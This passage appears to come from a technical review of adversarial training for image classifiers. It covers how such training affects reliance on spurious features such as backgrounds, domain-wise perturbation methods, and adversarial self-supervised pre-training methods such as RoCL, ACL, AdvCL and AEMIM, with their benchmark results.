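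The clean error is itself Gaussian, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2=(\theta-\theta^{\text{opt}})^\top\Sigma(\theta-\theta^{\text{opt}})+\sigma_w^2$. Its average size is therefore $c_1\sigma$, with $c_1=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$. Expanding the square, averaging and regrouping gives the adversarial loss

$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta)=c_2\,\sigma^2+\big(c_1\sigma+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2,\qquad c_2=1-c_1^2\approx0.36.$$

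The dual norm $\|\theta\|_q$ measures how far an attack can move the prediction. For an $\ell_2$ attack it is the Euclidean length of the weight vector, for an $\ell_\infty$ attack the sum of the absolute weights, and for an $\ell_1$ attack the largest absolute weight. Without an attack, the best weights are $\theta^{\text{opt}}$, with loss $\sigma^2$. Adversarial training trades some accuracy for a smaller dual norm, and moving weight onto spurious features can shrink the norm with little loss of accuracy.

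### A core feature and its copy

Suppose the target equals a core feature $x_1$ with variance 1, and a spurious feature $x_2$ is a perfect copy of $x_1$ in the training data. Any two weights that add up to 1 then predict the target exactly, so $\sigma=0$ and only the penalty $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$ distinguishes these models. In the last row below, the copy is instead three times as large as the core feature.

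| Model | Weights (core, copy) | $\ell_2$ penalty | $\ell_\infty$ penalty | Squared error if the copy becomes independent |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Core only | 1, 0 | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ | 0 |
| Equal split | ½, ½ | $0.71\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ | 0.5 |
| Copy only, scaled by 3 | 0, ⅓ | $0.33\varepsilon$ | $0.33\varepsilon$ | 2 |

Splitting the weight equally forces an $\ell_2$ attacker to divide the budget between two features, which cuts the penalty to $0.71\varepsilon$. It gains nothing against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker, who can change every feature by the full $\varepsilon$. If the copy is scaled up by a factor of 3, a weight of ⅓ on it is enough to predict the target, and changing the copy by $\varepsilon$ moves the prediction by only $\varepsilon/3$. The best model under $\ell_\infty$ therefore ignores the core feature.

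If the copy keeps its variance but becomes independent of the core feature at test time, the equal split predicts $\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2$ and has an expected squared error of $\tfrac14+\tfrac14=0.5$. The core-only model still makes no errors. The model that uses only the scaled copy has an expected squared error of 2, twice that of always predicting zero.

With a perfect copy, relying on the core feature doesn't lower the ordinary training loss either, and gradient descent from zero weights also ends at the equal split if both features have the same scale. A correlation of 0.95 gives a fairer comparison. With enough data, ordinary training then uses only the core feature, since the equal split has a squared error of 0.025 on clean data. Under an $\ell_2$ attack with $\varepsilon=0.2$, the core-only model still has the lower adversarial loss, 0.04 against 0.08. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, the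 equal split is slightly better, 0.239 against 0.25. The core-only model stops being optimal at an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.25.

Moayeri and colleagues computed the best weights in a model with two core and three spurious features. As the attack budget grew, the spurious features' share of the squared weights rose under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, but under $\ell_\infty$ attacks it rose only after they scaled up the spurious features. The effect was most extreme under $\ell_1$ attacks, which penalise the largest weight and so push all weights towards the same size. With a large $\ell_1$ budget, the spurious share therefore levelled off at three in five, the proportion of features that were spurious.

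### Backgrounds in ImageNet networks

To test whether deep networks behave similarly, Moayeri and colleagues compared ordinary ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks with 20 of the versions that Salman and colleagues had adversarially trained on ImageNet. For each architecture, these covered five $\ell_2$ budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five $\ell_\infty$ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255.

One test used two versions of ImageNet-9, a subset of ImageNet grouped into nine broad classes. One version places each object on a background from another image of the same class, and the other uses a background from a random class. The background gap is the drop in accuracy from the first version to the second, where the background is no longer informative. Nine of the ten $\ell_2$ networks had a larger gap than the ordinary network, but only five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks did, no more than expected by chance.

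Adversarially trained networks start with lower accuracy, so it also helps to compare relative drops. Swapping in random backgrounds lowered accuracy by 18.9% of its starting value for the ResNet-50 trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 5, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50. That was the largest $\ell_2$ budget, and it reduced clean ImageNet accuracy from 75.8% to 56.1%. Lower accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference between the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ networks, though, because their clean accuracy was similar at each of the five budget levels (the $\ell_\infty$ ResNet-50 reached 54.5% at the largest).

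The Waterbirds test is more directly relevant to reusing features. Moayeri and colleagues froze each feature extractor, fitted a linear probe to the biased Waterbirds training set, and compared accuracy on birds with matching and mismatched backgrounds. All ten $\ell_2$ networks and six of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks had a larger accuracy gap than the ordinary baseline, and the gap grew almost steadily with the perturbation budget.

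Some of that gap may come from the probe rather than the features. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) notes that linear classifiers trained on frozen features by stochastic gradient descent can reach drastically different solutions, some with higher worst-group accuracy. Training the probe on balanced backgrounds would show how much core information the features contain, whereas training it on the biased data also measures how easily it picks up the spurious cue.

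ObjectNet has the advantage of using real photographs, which workers took of household objects in their own homes, in unusual positions and from unusual angles. It shares 113 object classes with ImageNet. Adversarially trained networks kept a smaller fraction of their ImageNet accuracy on ObjectNet than ordinary networks did. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this to spurious features, but ObjectNet changes rotation and viewpoint as well as background. Comparing these fractions also assumes that ordinary networks with lower ImageNet accuracy would lose ObjectNet accuracy in the same proportion. If they lose more, part of the difference arises because the adversarially trained networks are less accurate overall, not because they rely more on spurious features.

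Another test compared the accuracy lost when noise was added to the object with the accuracy lost when it was added to the background. On RIVAL10, which has ten broad classes, both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ adversarially trained networks became less sensitive to the object relative to the background. On Salient ImageNet-1M, which has all 1,000 classes, only the $\ell_2$ networks did. The linear model offers a possible explanation. With 1,000 classes, many have similar backgrounds, so a small change may be enough to make one background resemble another. The spurious feature would then have a smaller effective scale, and $\ell_\infty$ training would rely on it less.

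Spurious features can also directly help networks withstand attacks. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images red or green according to their class and trained ordinary ResNet-18 networks on them. The more reliably the tint indicated the class, the better the networks withstood attacks, as long as the test images were tinted the same way. The benefit was up to four times as large under attack as on clean images. This contradicts the view that adversarial vulnerability always comes from spurious correlations.

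### Why the ImageNet-C results disagree

Moayeri and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet-C was a roughly constant fraction of accuracy on ImageNet across their networks. By that measure, adversarial training gave no protection against corruption beyond what clean accuracy would predict. However, Yi and colleagues reported that adversarial training more than doubled accuracy on ImageNet-C.

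The perturbation budgets cannot account for this. Yi and colleagues used an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.25 and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255 on ImageNet, and the other experiment included both. The choice of corruptions also matters little. Moayeri and colleagues left out weather corruptions, but without them, the gain from $\ell_2$ training in Yi and colleagues' results is still about 20 points.

The likeliest explanation is the suspiciously low accuracy of their ordinary network. Dividing accuracy on corrupted images by accuracy on clean ones makes the comparison easier:

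| Experiment | Ordinary | $\ell_2$ adversarial | $\ell_\infty$ adversarial |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Yi and colleagues, ImageNet-C | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Kireev and colleagues, 100-class ImageNet-C | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Kireev and colleagues, CIFAR-10-C | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

In the first row, the two adversarially trained networks have the same ratio even though their clean accuracies differ by five points, as expected if the fraction is constant. Only the ordinary network has a different ratio. With a ratio of 0.49, it would classify about 36% of corrupted images correctly, the same as the $\ell_2$ network. The ratios from Kireev and colleagues also barely change on the ImageNet subset, but they rise clearly on CIFAR-10. The evidence that plain adversarial training protects against corruption is therefore much better for small images than for ImageNet.

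Neither result settles whether a network relies on spurious features. Noise and blur damage the object and the background together but leave the correlation between them intact, so a network can do well on ImageNet-C while relying heavily on backgrounds.

### Can purified features still be spurious?

Feature purification does not rule out this kind of reliance. It removes faint mixtures of features from hidden units, but the linear model concerns how much weight the output gives to each feature. A network could have one unit that responds only to the bird and another that responds only to water, and give half the weight to each. Both units would be pure, but a waterbird on land would activate only the bird unit.

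A preference for small dual norms can produce both effects. Small weights on many weakly predictive features increase the norm but barely improve accuracy, so adversarial training removes them. Moving half the weight from a core feature to an equally predictive spurious one lowers the $\ell_2$ norm without reducing accuracy, as long as the correlation holds.

If the units are pure, fitting a new head that gives the water unit no weight should repair the network. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) reproduced a method that retrains only the last layer on group-balanced data, and confirmed that it improves worst-group accuracy. That supports the idea for ordinary networks. The Waterbirds probes of Moayeri and colleagues do not test it for adversarially trained networks, because every head learned from the biased training set.

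### When ℓ∞ training reduces reliance

Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that their theory treats core and spurious features as separate parts of the input, which suits an object and its background better than an object and its colour. The theory also describes the expected adversarial loss, not what training finds from a limited number of examples. They also found some $\ell_\infty$-trained Wide ResNet-50s with smaller background gaps than the ordinary network. The linear model can explain why $\ell_\infty$ training might ignore a spurious feature, but not why it would reduce existing reliance on one.

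Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, offer a possible explanation. They study a linear classifier with two Gaussian features. The core feature always agrees with the label, and the spurious one agrees in a share $\zeta$ of the training examples. To make the analysis tractable, they replace adversarial training with a two-stage procedure in which they train a classifier on clean data, perturb the data against it, and train a second classifier on the perturbed data. They then measure accuracy on balanced data, where the spurious feature carries no information about the label.

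Under $\ell_\infty$, the second classifier relied less on the spurious feature when the bias was moderate. When the bias was severe, it did so only if the core feature separated the classes more easily than the spurious one. If the bias was severe and the spurious feature was easier, either norm could lower accuracy on balanced data.

To see roughly why, suppose each feature has mean $+1$ or $-1$, depending on the class it indicates. The product of feature and label then averages 1 over the training data for the core feature and $2\zeta-1$ for the spurious one. An $\ell_\infty$ attack with budget 0.05 lowers both averages by 0.05.

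- At $\zeta=0.6$, the core average falls from 1 to 0.95, a loss of 5%, while the spurious average falls from 0.2 to 0.15, a loss of 25%. The perturbed data therefore favour the core feature.
- At $\zeta=0.95$, the spurious average falls from 0.9 to 0.85, a loss of about 6%, so the advantage almost disappears.
- If the spurious feature also has means twice as far apart, its average falls from 1.8 to 1.75, a loss of about 3%, and the perturbed data favour the spurious feature.

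An $\ell_2$ attack instead perturbs each feature in proportion to the classifier's weight on it, so it mainly perturbs the core feature when the classifier relies mainly on that feature.

The predictions held for linear classifiers on synthetic data, including when the researchers perturbed the data at every training step. They did not test real images because they had no good way to measure or control how easily a network can separate each feature. Their results make the mixed $\ell_\infty$ findings on ImageNet-9 less surprising, but do not show which ImageNet features would gain or lose influence.

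*Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) provides some evidence from real images, though not about adversarial training itself. It follows an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, who trained networks on images perturbed towards a wrong class and labelled as that class. On Waterbirds, networks trained this way on adversarial perturbations relied heavily on the background. Those trained on plausible counterfactuals, which change an image more realistically towards the target class, had worst-group accuracy 12% above standard training. Perturbations that fool an ordinary network can therefore carry a lot of information about the background, although adversarial training would pair them with the correct label.

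### Perturbing a whole domain at once

Ordinary adversarial training computes a separate perturbation for every image, which can damage the object as easily as the background. Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, proposed domain-wise adversarial training (DAT), which uses one perturbation $\delta_e$ for all images from a training domain $e$:

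$$\min_\theta\sum_e\;\max_{\|\delta_e\|\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_e}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta_e),y\big).$$

At each step, the algorithm takes a batch from one domain, updates that domain's perturbation by one step of gradient ascent and projects it back within the size limit. It then adds the perturbation to every image in the batch and updates the network. If a domain consists of animals on grass, the animals differ in shape and position but the grass looks much the same in every image, so a shared perturbation should mostly affect the grass.

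When the perturbation budget is small, ordinary adversarial training adds a penalty equal to the average length of the loss gradients for individual images, while DAT penalises the length of the average gradient. Suppose two images have gradients $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, where the first coordinate stands for the background and the second for the object. The average length is $\sqrt2$, and background and object contribute equally to it. The average gradient is $(1,0)$, so DAT's penalty depends only on the background.

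Xin and colleagues also connect DAT to invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method for learning features on which the same head is optimal in every training domain. They prove that the penalty in the practical version of IRM is the square of a reweighted DAT penalty.

DAT was tested on two datasets dominated by correlation shift: Colored MNIST, where a digit's colour is spurious, and NICO, where objects appear in different contexts. PACS and Terra Incognita, which contains wildlife photographs from different locations, represent diversity shift.

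| Method | Colored MNIST | NICO | PACS | Terra Incognita |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 58.5% | 72.1% | 81.5% | 42.6% |
| Adversarial, per image | 57.9% | 70.5% | 82.0% | 42.6% |
| Adversarial, one perturbation for all domains | 58.7% | 69.1% | 80.7% | 41.9% |
| IRM | 70.2% | 73.3% | 81.1% | 42.0% |
| DAT | 68.4% | 72.6% | 82.0% | 42.7% |

Per-image adversarial training does slightly worse than ordinary training on both correlation-shift datasets, as Moayeri and colleagues' objection would suggest. DAT clearly beats ordinary training only on Colored MNIST, which is synthetic. Its advantage on NICO is half a point, with an uncertainty of 1.7 points. Xin and colleagues also used the swapped ImageNet-9 backgrounds to test whether DAT reduces dependence on the background, and found a small gain. After training on backgrounds from the matching class, DAT reached 72.6% on random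 backgrounds, compared with 71.9% for ordinary training.

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced two methods that give the shared perturbation more structure. MAT learns several perturbations for each domain and adds a weighted combination of them to every image. LDAT builds each domain's perturbation as a product of two small matrices, which restricts it to simple, repeating patterns like those in grass or snow.

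On NICO, MAT reached 74.2% and LDAT 74.4%, compared with 73.2% for ordinary training and 69.7% for per-image adversarial training. The gain was much larger on Colored MNIST, where MAT reached 65.4% and ordinary training 28.1%. The link between colour and label reverses in that test, so a classifier that follows colour does worse than guessing between the two classes. However, Wang and colleagues chose the settings for this dataset using data from the test domain, which a real application would not have. MAT was also sensitive to those settings. With 200 perturbations per domain instead of at most 20, its accuracy fell to 34.9%, with an uncertainty of 20 points.

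Their theorem offers limited support. In a simple linear model, it gives a lower bound on reliance on the spurious feature. Under certain conditions, this bound does not keep rising as the spurious correlation gets stronger, whereas the bound for ordinary training does. But actual reliance can exceed the lower bound, so the theorem does not guarantee that MAT or LDAT keeps reliance small.

It is also unclear how to use these methods in pre-training. They work best with several labelled domains whose backgrounds or styles differ, and ImageNet has no domain labels. When Xin and colleagues trained on a single domain, DAT used only one perturbation for the entire dataset. Its accuracy was 46.0% on Colored MNIST, compared with 45.8% for ordinary training, and 64.4% on NICO, compared with 63.2%. Both differences are well within the uncertainty.

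## How can a network be adversarially pre-trained without labels?

An attack does not need a class label, because PGD can raise the loss of a self-supervised task instead. Researchers have therefore built adversarial versions of rotation prediction, contrastive learning, masked-image modelling and image–text training. On CIFAR-10, the best of these methods resist attacks about as well as adversarial training with labels, provided that the features are then frozen or fine-tuned adversarially. There is much less evidence on distribution shift. Researchers tested only two of these methods on natural shifts such as sketches: adversarial masked-image pre-training and ΔCLIP, an adversarially trained image–text model. The other studies tested attacks and, at most, artificial corruptions.

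### How vulnerable are ordinary self-supervised features?

Self-supervised training by itself gives almost no protection against adversarial attacks. In *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on unlabelled CIFAR-10 images with SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, and then fitted a linear probe. The probe classified 91.3% of clean test images correctly, but only 0.6% under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of size 8/255.

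Masked autoencoders (MAE), which learn by filling in hidden parts of images, are also fragile. *AEMIM* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested an MAE network after ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet. Its accuracy was 83.6% on clean images, 42.8% under single-step FGSM with a budget of 1/255, and 11.9% under 20-step PGD with only about half that budget.

More data does not solve the problem. CLIP, OpenAI's image–text model, learned from 400 million captioned images. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) attacked one version of it on 15 datasets, including ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Its accuracy was 0% on every dataset.

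### Attacking rotation and jigsaw tasks

*Adversarial Robustness* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) applied adversarial training to three pretext tasks: rotation prediction, Jigsaw and Selfie. In Jigsaw, the network predicts how the pieces of an image have been shuffled. In Selfie, it chooses the right patch to fill each gap in an image. The objective is the same as in supervised adversarial training, except that the pretext task's loss replaces the classification loss. For rotation, PGD looks for a perturbation that makes the network predict the wrong angle, and training then teaches the network to predict the right angle despite the perturbation.

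Chen and colleagues used CIFAR-10 for both pre-training and fine-tuning. They transferred the first three blocks of a ResNet-50, then either froze those blocks and trained the rest or fine-tuned the whole network. Each cell below gives accuracy on clean images and under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255.

| Pre-training | Fine-tuning | Selfie | Rotation | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
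| None | Full, adversarial | 84.7% / 47.2% | 84.7% / 47.2% | 84.7% / 47.2% |
| Ordinary | Full, adversarial | 85.6% / 50.4% | 86.7% / 51.0% | 85.2% / 50.9% |
| Adversarial | Full, adversarial | 86.0% / 51.1% | 85.7% / 50.4% | 84.5% / 49.6% |
| Adversarial | Frozen blocks, ordinary | 78.9% / 6.3% | 86.8% / 18.2% | 80.5% / 2.7% |
| Adversarial | Frozen blocks, adversarial | 74.3% / 37.7% | 82.3% / 45.1% | 72.8% / 32.6% |
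| Adversarial | Full, ordinary | 94.7% / 0.0% | 94.8% / 0.0% | 93.1% / 0.0% |

Full fine-tuning on clean images removed all resistance to attack, whichever task the network had learned. This is a serious limitation because most people use ordinary full fine-tuning on pre-trained networks.

The headline gain of 3.8 points is the improvement of adversarial Selfie pre-training over no pre-training, and ordinary pre-training already provides most of it. For rotation and jigsaw, making the pretext task adversarial slightly lowered the final accuracy under attack. Adversarial pre-training also cut fine-tuning from 99 epochs to between 46 and 50, but ordinary pre-training cut it to between 45 and 60. These results therefore support self-supervised pre-training before adversarial fine-tuning more than they support making that pre-training adversarial.

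*On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness* (2021) similarly found that adversarial self-supervised pre-training helped when plain adversarial training followed it, but gave no significant benefit when the later training also included a self-supervised task.

Chen and colleagues noticed that perturbations that fooled a network pre-trained on one task often failed against a network pre-trained on another, so they combined the three tasks in two ways. Pre-training on all three at once, with a loss term that encourages the tasks to be vulnerable to perturbations in different directions, raised accuracy under attack to 52.2% but lowered clean accuracy to 83.0%. Averaging the predictions of three separately fine-tuned networks worked better, with 54.6% accuracy under attack and 86.0% on clean images, but it requires running three networks for each prediction.

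### RoCL: making the network confuse two images

Kim and colleagues applied the same idea to contrastive learning in a method called Robust Contrastive Learning (RoCL). SimCLR takes one altered view of an image and asks which of many other views shows the same image. Let $s^+$ be the cosine similarity between the features of the two matching views, and $s^-_k$ the similarity to a view of another image $k$. The loss is

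$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}=-\log\frac{\exp(s^+/\tau)}{\exp(s^+/\tau)+\sum_k\exp(s^-_k/\tau)},$$

where the temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between similarities. The fraction can be read as the probability of the correct match. In effect, every image is its own class, so an attacker can try to make the network mistake one image for another.

Suppose there is only one other image and $\tau=0.5$. If a view has similarity 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to the other image, the probability of the correct match is 83% and the loss is 0.18. If an attack changes these similarities to 0.3 and 0.7, the probability falls to 31% and the loss rises to 1.17.

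RoCL trains as follows.

1. Make two random views of each image by cropping, flipping and changing colours.
2. Perturb the first view with seven steps of PGD, within a budget of 8/255, to raise its contrastive loss against the second view and the views of other images.
3. Treat the perturbed view as a third view of the same image, and update the network to bring all three views together and push other images away.
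4. Add a small extra loss that directly matches the perturbed view with the second clean view.
5. After 1,000 epochs, discard the small network that computed the features for the contrastive loss and keep the feature extractor.

Labels enter only when someone trains a classifier on the result. The figures below are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with attacks at 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
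|---|---:|---:|
| Adversarial training with labels | 81.6% | 44.5% |
| RoCL, linear probe trained on clean images | 83.7% | 40.3% |
| RoCL, linear probe trained on attacked images | 80.4% | 47.7% |
| RoCL, adversarial full fine-tuning | 80.3% | 40.8% |

The linear probes came close to adversarial training with labels, or slightly exceeded it. Full adversarial fine-tuning was less reliable. It did worse than adversarial training from scratch with ResNet-18, but with ResNet-50 it raised accuracy under attack from 46.8% to 50.6%. RoCL also resisted some attacks not used in training, reaching 76.2% under a large $\ell_1$ attack, compared with 55.7% for supervised adversarial training. Under a small $\ell_2$ attack, however, it reached only 66.4%, compared with 72.3% for supervised adversarial training.

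Pre-training and testing both used CIFAR-10 images. When Kim and colleagues pre-trained on CIFAR-100 instead and fitted a linear probe to CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was only 18.6%, almost the same as the 18.5% that Xing and colleagues later found for adversarial contrastive pre-training on CIFAR-100. Kim and colleagues did not test corruption or natural shift.

### Adversarial Contrastive Learning: which views to attack

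RoCL perturbs one view of each image. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, compared several choices in a framework called Adversarial Contrastive Learning (ACL). One version attacks both views and another attacks only one. The third, called dual stream, computes one loss on a clean pair and another on an attacked pair:

$$\ell=\ell_{\text{con}}(\tilde x_i,\tilde x_j)+\ell_{\text{con}}(\tilde x_i+\delta_i,\;\tilde x_j+\delta_j).$$

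Here $\tilde x_i$ and $\tilde x_j$ are two views of an image, and PGD chooses $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$ together to raise the second loss. The network processes clean and attacked views with the same weights, except for separate batch-normalisation parameters, as in AdvProp. Jiang and colleagues pre-trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in each way, then fine-tuned the whole network adversarially.

| Pre-training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
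|---|---:|---:|
| None | 79.9% | 49.4% |
| SimCLR, no attack | 81.6% | 50.0% |
| ACL, both views attacked | 78.7% | 50.1% |
| ACL, one view attacked | 80.8% | 52.1% |
| ACL, dual stream | 82.2% | 52.8% |

The adversarial part of pre-training helped in this experiment, unlike in those with rotation and jigsaw. Dual-stream ACL raised accuracy under attack by 2.9 points over ordinary SimCLR and also slightly raised clean accuracy. Attacking both views without a clean pair lowered clean accuracy below that of a network with no pre-training. The benefit of dual-stream pre-training was smaller for a Wide ResNet, a larger network, whose accuracy under attack rose from 55.5% to 56.7%.

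The separate normalisation was essential. With one shared set of parameters, dual-stream accuracy under attack fell to 40.1%. The effect was even clearer with a linear probe trained on clean images, which reached 91.0% on clean images and 0.2% under attack with the clean normalisation, compared with 79.8% and 30.3% with the adversarial normalisation. All other feature extractor weights were identical, so adversarial pre-training does not guarantee robust features unless the right normalisation is used. Training the probe on attacked images raised accuracy under attack to 44.2% but lowered clean accuracy to 74.2%.

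ACL was most useful when labels were scarce. Jiang and colleagues kept the labels of only 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, trained a network on those, and used it to predict labels for the rest before adversarial training. The final network reached 75.7% accuracy on clean images and 50.7% under attack when it started from ACL features, compared with 53.5% and 37.8% when it started from adversarial Selfie features. The difference came mainly from the predicted labels, of which 86.7% were correct with ACL and 46.8% with Selfie.

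Jiang and colleagues also found that, after adversarial fine-tuning, ACL beat Selfie by an average of 2.4 points on 19 "unforeseen attacks". These attacks are probably common corruptions, since they include Gaussian noise and the paper lists CIFAR-10-C among its datasets. If so, this is some evidence that ACL helps under corruption shift, but only relative to another adversarial method and only after adversarial fine-tuning. They did not test domain shift or correlation shift.

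### AdvCL: keeping robustness with a clean linear probe

Contrastive learning teaches a network to tell individual images apart, whereas a classifier has to group them. Under attack, a network might still match each photograph with its altered copy, yet represent some dogs and cats so similarly that a small perturbation changes the predicted class. *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduces AdvCL, which is designed to reduce this mismatch so that a linear probe trained only on clean images remains robust.

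They made three changes. First, they attack the whole original image instead of a cropped and recoloured view, because attacks at test time also target whole images. Second, they add a view $x_h$ that contains only the high spatial frequencies of the image, meaning its edges and fine detail. Third, they give each image an artificial class. A separate pre-trained network computes features for the images, a clustering algorithm groups them, and the group number $c$ becomes the label. The full objective is

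$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_x\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell_{\text{con}}\big(\tau_1(x),\tau_2(x),x+\delta,x_h\big)+\lambda\min_{\theta,\phi}\mathbb{E}_{(x,c)}\max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell_{\text{CE}}\big(\phi(f_\theta(x+\delta')),c\big).$$

The first term is a contrastive loss over four views, where $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are random alterations. The second is ordinary adversarial training on the artificial classes, using the feature extractor $f_\theta$, a head $\phi$ and the cross-entropy loss $\ell_{\text{CE}}$.

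Most of the benefit came from attacking the whole image. Attacking altered views gave the linear probe 42.1% to 43.5% accuracy under PGD. Attacking the whole image gave 50.2%, and adding the high-frequency view raised this only to 50.5%. Without artificial classes, the full method would have reached 48.9%, with clean accuracy three points lower. Artificial classes don't require outside data, since clustering the features of a SimCLR network trained only on CIFAR-10 gave 50.1%.

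Fan and colleagues compared AdvCL with the earlier methods on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18. They tested the networks with PGD and the stronger AutoAttack. The last column gives pre-training time on four TITAN Xp graphics cards.

| Pre-training | Clean probe: clean | Clean probe: PGD | Clean probe: AutoAttack | Adversarial full fine-tuning: clean | Adversarial full fine-tuning: AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
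| Adversarial, with labels | 79.8% | 44.4% | 42.2% | 79.9% | 46.2% | 4 |
| Three pretext tasks | 78.3% | 18.2% | 16.1% | 81.2% | 48.1% | 291 |
| RoCL | 79.9% | 39.5% | 28.4% | 81.0% | 47.9% | 34 |
| ACL | 77.9% | 42.9% | 39.1% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 35 |
| AdvCL | 80.9% | 50.5% | 42.6% | 83.6% | 49.8% | 105 |

RoCL scores 11 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, so the original experiments made it look more robust than it is. AdvCL scores eight points lower, which reduces its lead over adversarial training with labels from six points to less than half a point. Matching a method that uses labels is still a good result for pre-training without them. After adversarial full fine-tuning, the four label-free methods are within two points of each other under AutoAttack.

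Results also depend on the details of the probe. Fan and colleagues measured 42.9% under PGD for ACL with a clean linear probe, while Jiang and colleagues reported 30.3% for the same kind of test. Small differences between methods from different papers are therefore hard to interpret.

One argument for AdvCL is that people can quickly adapt its pre-trained network to new tasks. Training a linear probe took about two minutes, compared with almost an hour for adversarial full fine-tuning. But pre-training took 105 hours, while supervised adversarial training from scratch took four, so AdvCL saves time overall only if people reuse the network for dozens of tasks.

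Results are also weaker when the features are reused on another dataset. A linear probe trained on clean STL-10 images, using AdvCL features learned from CIFAR-10, reached 63.7% accuracy on clean images and 25.7% under AutoAttack. Features from adversarial pre-training with labels gave 54.7% and 22.3%. This does not test OOD accuracy because the probe was trained on labelled STL-10 images, even though these differ from CIFAR-10 images. Fan and colleagues did not measure accuracy under corruption or natural shift.

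### When an attacked view resembles another image

The contrastive methods assume that an attacked view still shows the same image and should have similar features. Yu, Lou and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE* that this can make the loss push features in conflicting directions. Suppose an attack moves the features of a dog image close to those of a cat image. The loss then pulls the clean dog image's features towards those of its attacked view, and so towards the cat's, while also pushing them away from the cat's.

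Their main remedy is to let the attacked view move towards the clean one more than the reverse. The two movements become more equal as training makes the attacked views less confusing. They also put more weight on pushing attacked views away from other images. Both changes improved on RoCL and AdvCL in their tests. They found that AdvCL overfits when trained for the original 1,000 epochs and does better after 400, which would cut its training time by more than half.

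### Masked images

Masked-image modelling, of which the masked autoencoder (MAE) is one form, trains a network to reconstruct the hidden part of an image from the visible part. An attacker can perturb the visible part to make the reconstruction worse. The survey *Adversarial Pretraining of Self-Supervised Deep Networks* (2022) reviews this kind of adversarial pre-training, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting* (2023) used it as a baseline for MAE. The PGD attack in the 2023 paper changes only the visible patches, because the encoder never receives the hidden ones.

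Xiang and colleagues tried the reconstruction loss as the attack's target and found a problem. During training, the network became much better at reconstructing images from attacked inputs than from clean ones, which suggested that it was neglecting the original task. In their own method, AEMIM, the attack instead moves the encoder's features as far as possible from the features of the clean image:

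$$\max_{\|x_a-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;d\big(E(x_a^m),\,E(x^m)\big),$$

where $E$ is the encoder, $d$ is the distance between features, and $m$ means that the program has hidden 75% of the patches. The attack starts from random noise, because the distance is zero if the two images are identical. The network then learns to reconstruct the original image from both the clean and the attacked input, with separate normalisation layers for each. After pre-training, Xiang and colleagues discard the adversarial layers.

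AEMIM provides the best evidence here on distribution shift, because the researchers compared it with the same network trained without attacks. They pre-trained a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on unlabelled ImageNet images, then fully fine-tuned it on clean, labelled ones. Compute is relative to 300 epochs of MAE. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs selected because ordinary classifiers misclassify them. For ImageNet-C, lower error is better.

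| Pre-training | Cost | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-C (mCE) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MAE, 800 epochs | 2.7 | 83.3% | 35.3% | 48.3% | 34.4% | 51.9 |
| MAE, 1,600 epochs | 5.3 | 83.6% | 35.9% | 48.3% | 34.5% | 51.7 |
| Fast AEMIM, 800 epochs | 3.5 | 83.6% | 37.6% | 49.7% | 36.0% | 49.6 |
| AEMIM, 800 epochs | 6.1 | 83.8% | 38.0% | 50.6% | 36.5% | 49.3 |

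AEMIM scores about two points higher than the longer MAE run on each shifted dataset, but only 0.2 points higher on ImageNet. Extra training alone probably doesn't explain the gain under shift, because doubling the length of MAE training hardly changed those results. The fast version of AEMIM, which attacks only a quarter of the images and uses one step instead of two, keeps most of the gain and takes less compute than the longer MAE run.

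The improvement also survives ordinary full fine-tuning, which destroyed resistance to attack in Chen and colleagues' experiments. AEMIM adds little resistance to attack. Accuracy under a PGD attack with a budget of about half a pixel level on the 0–255 scale rose from 11.9% to 16.0%. Its benefit is therefore closer to AdvProp's.

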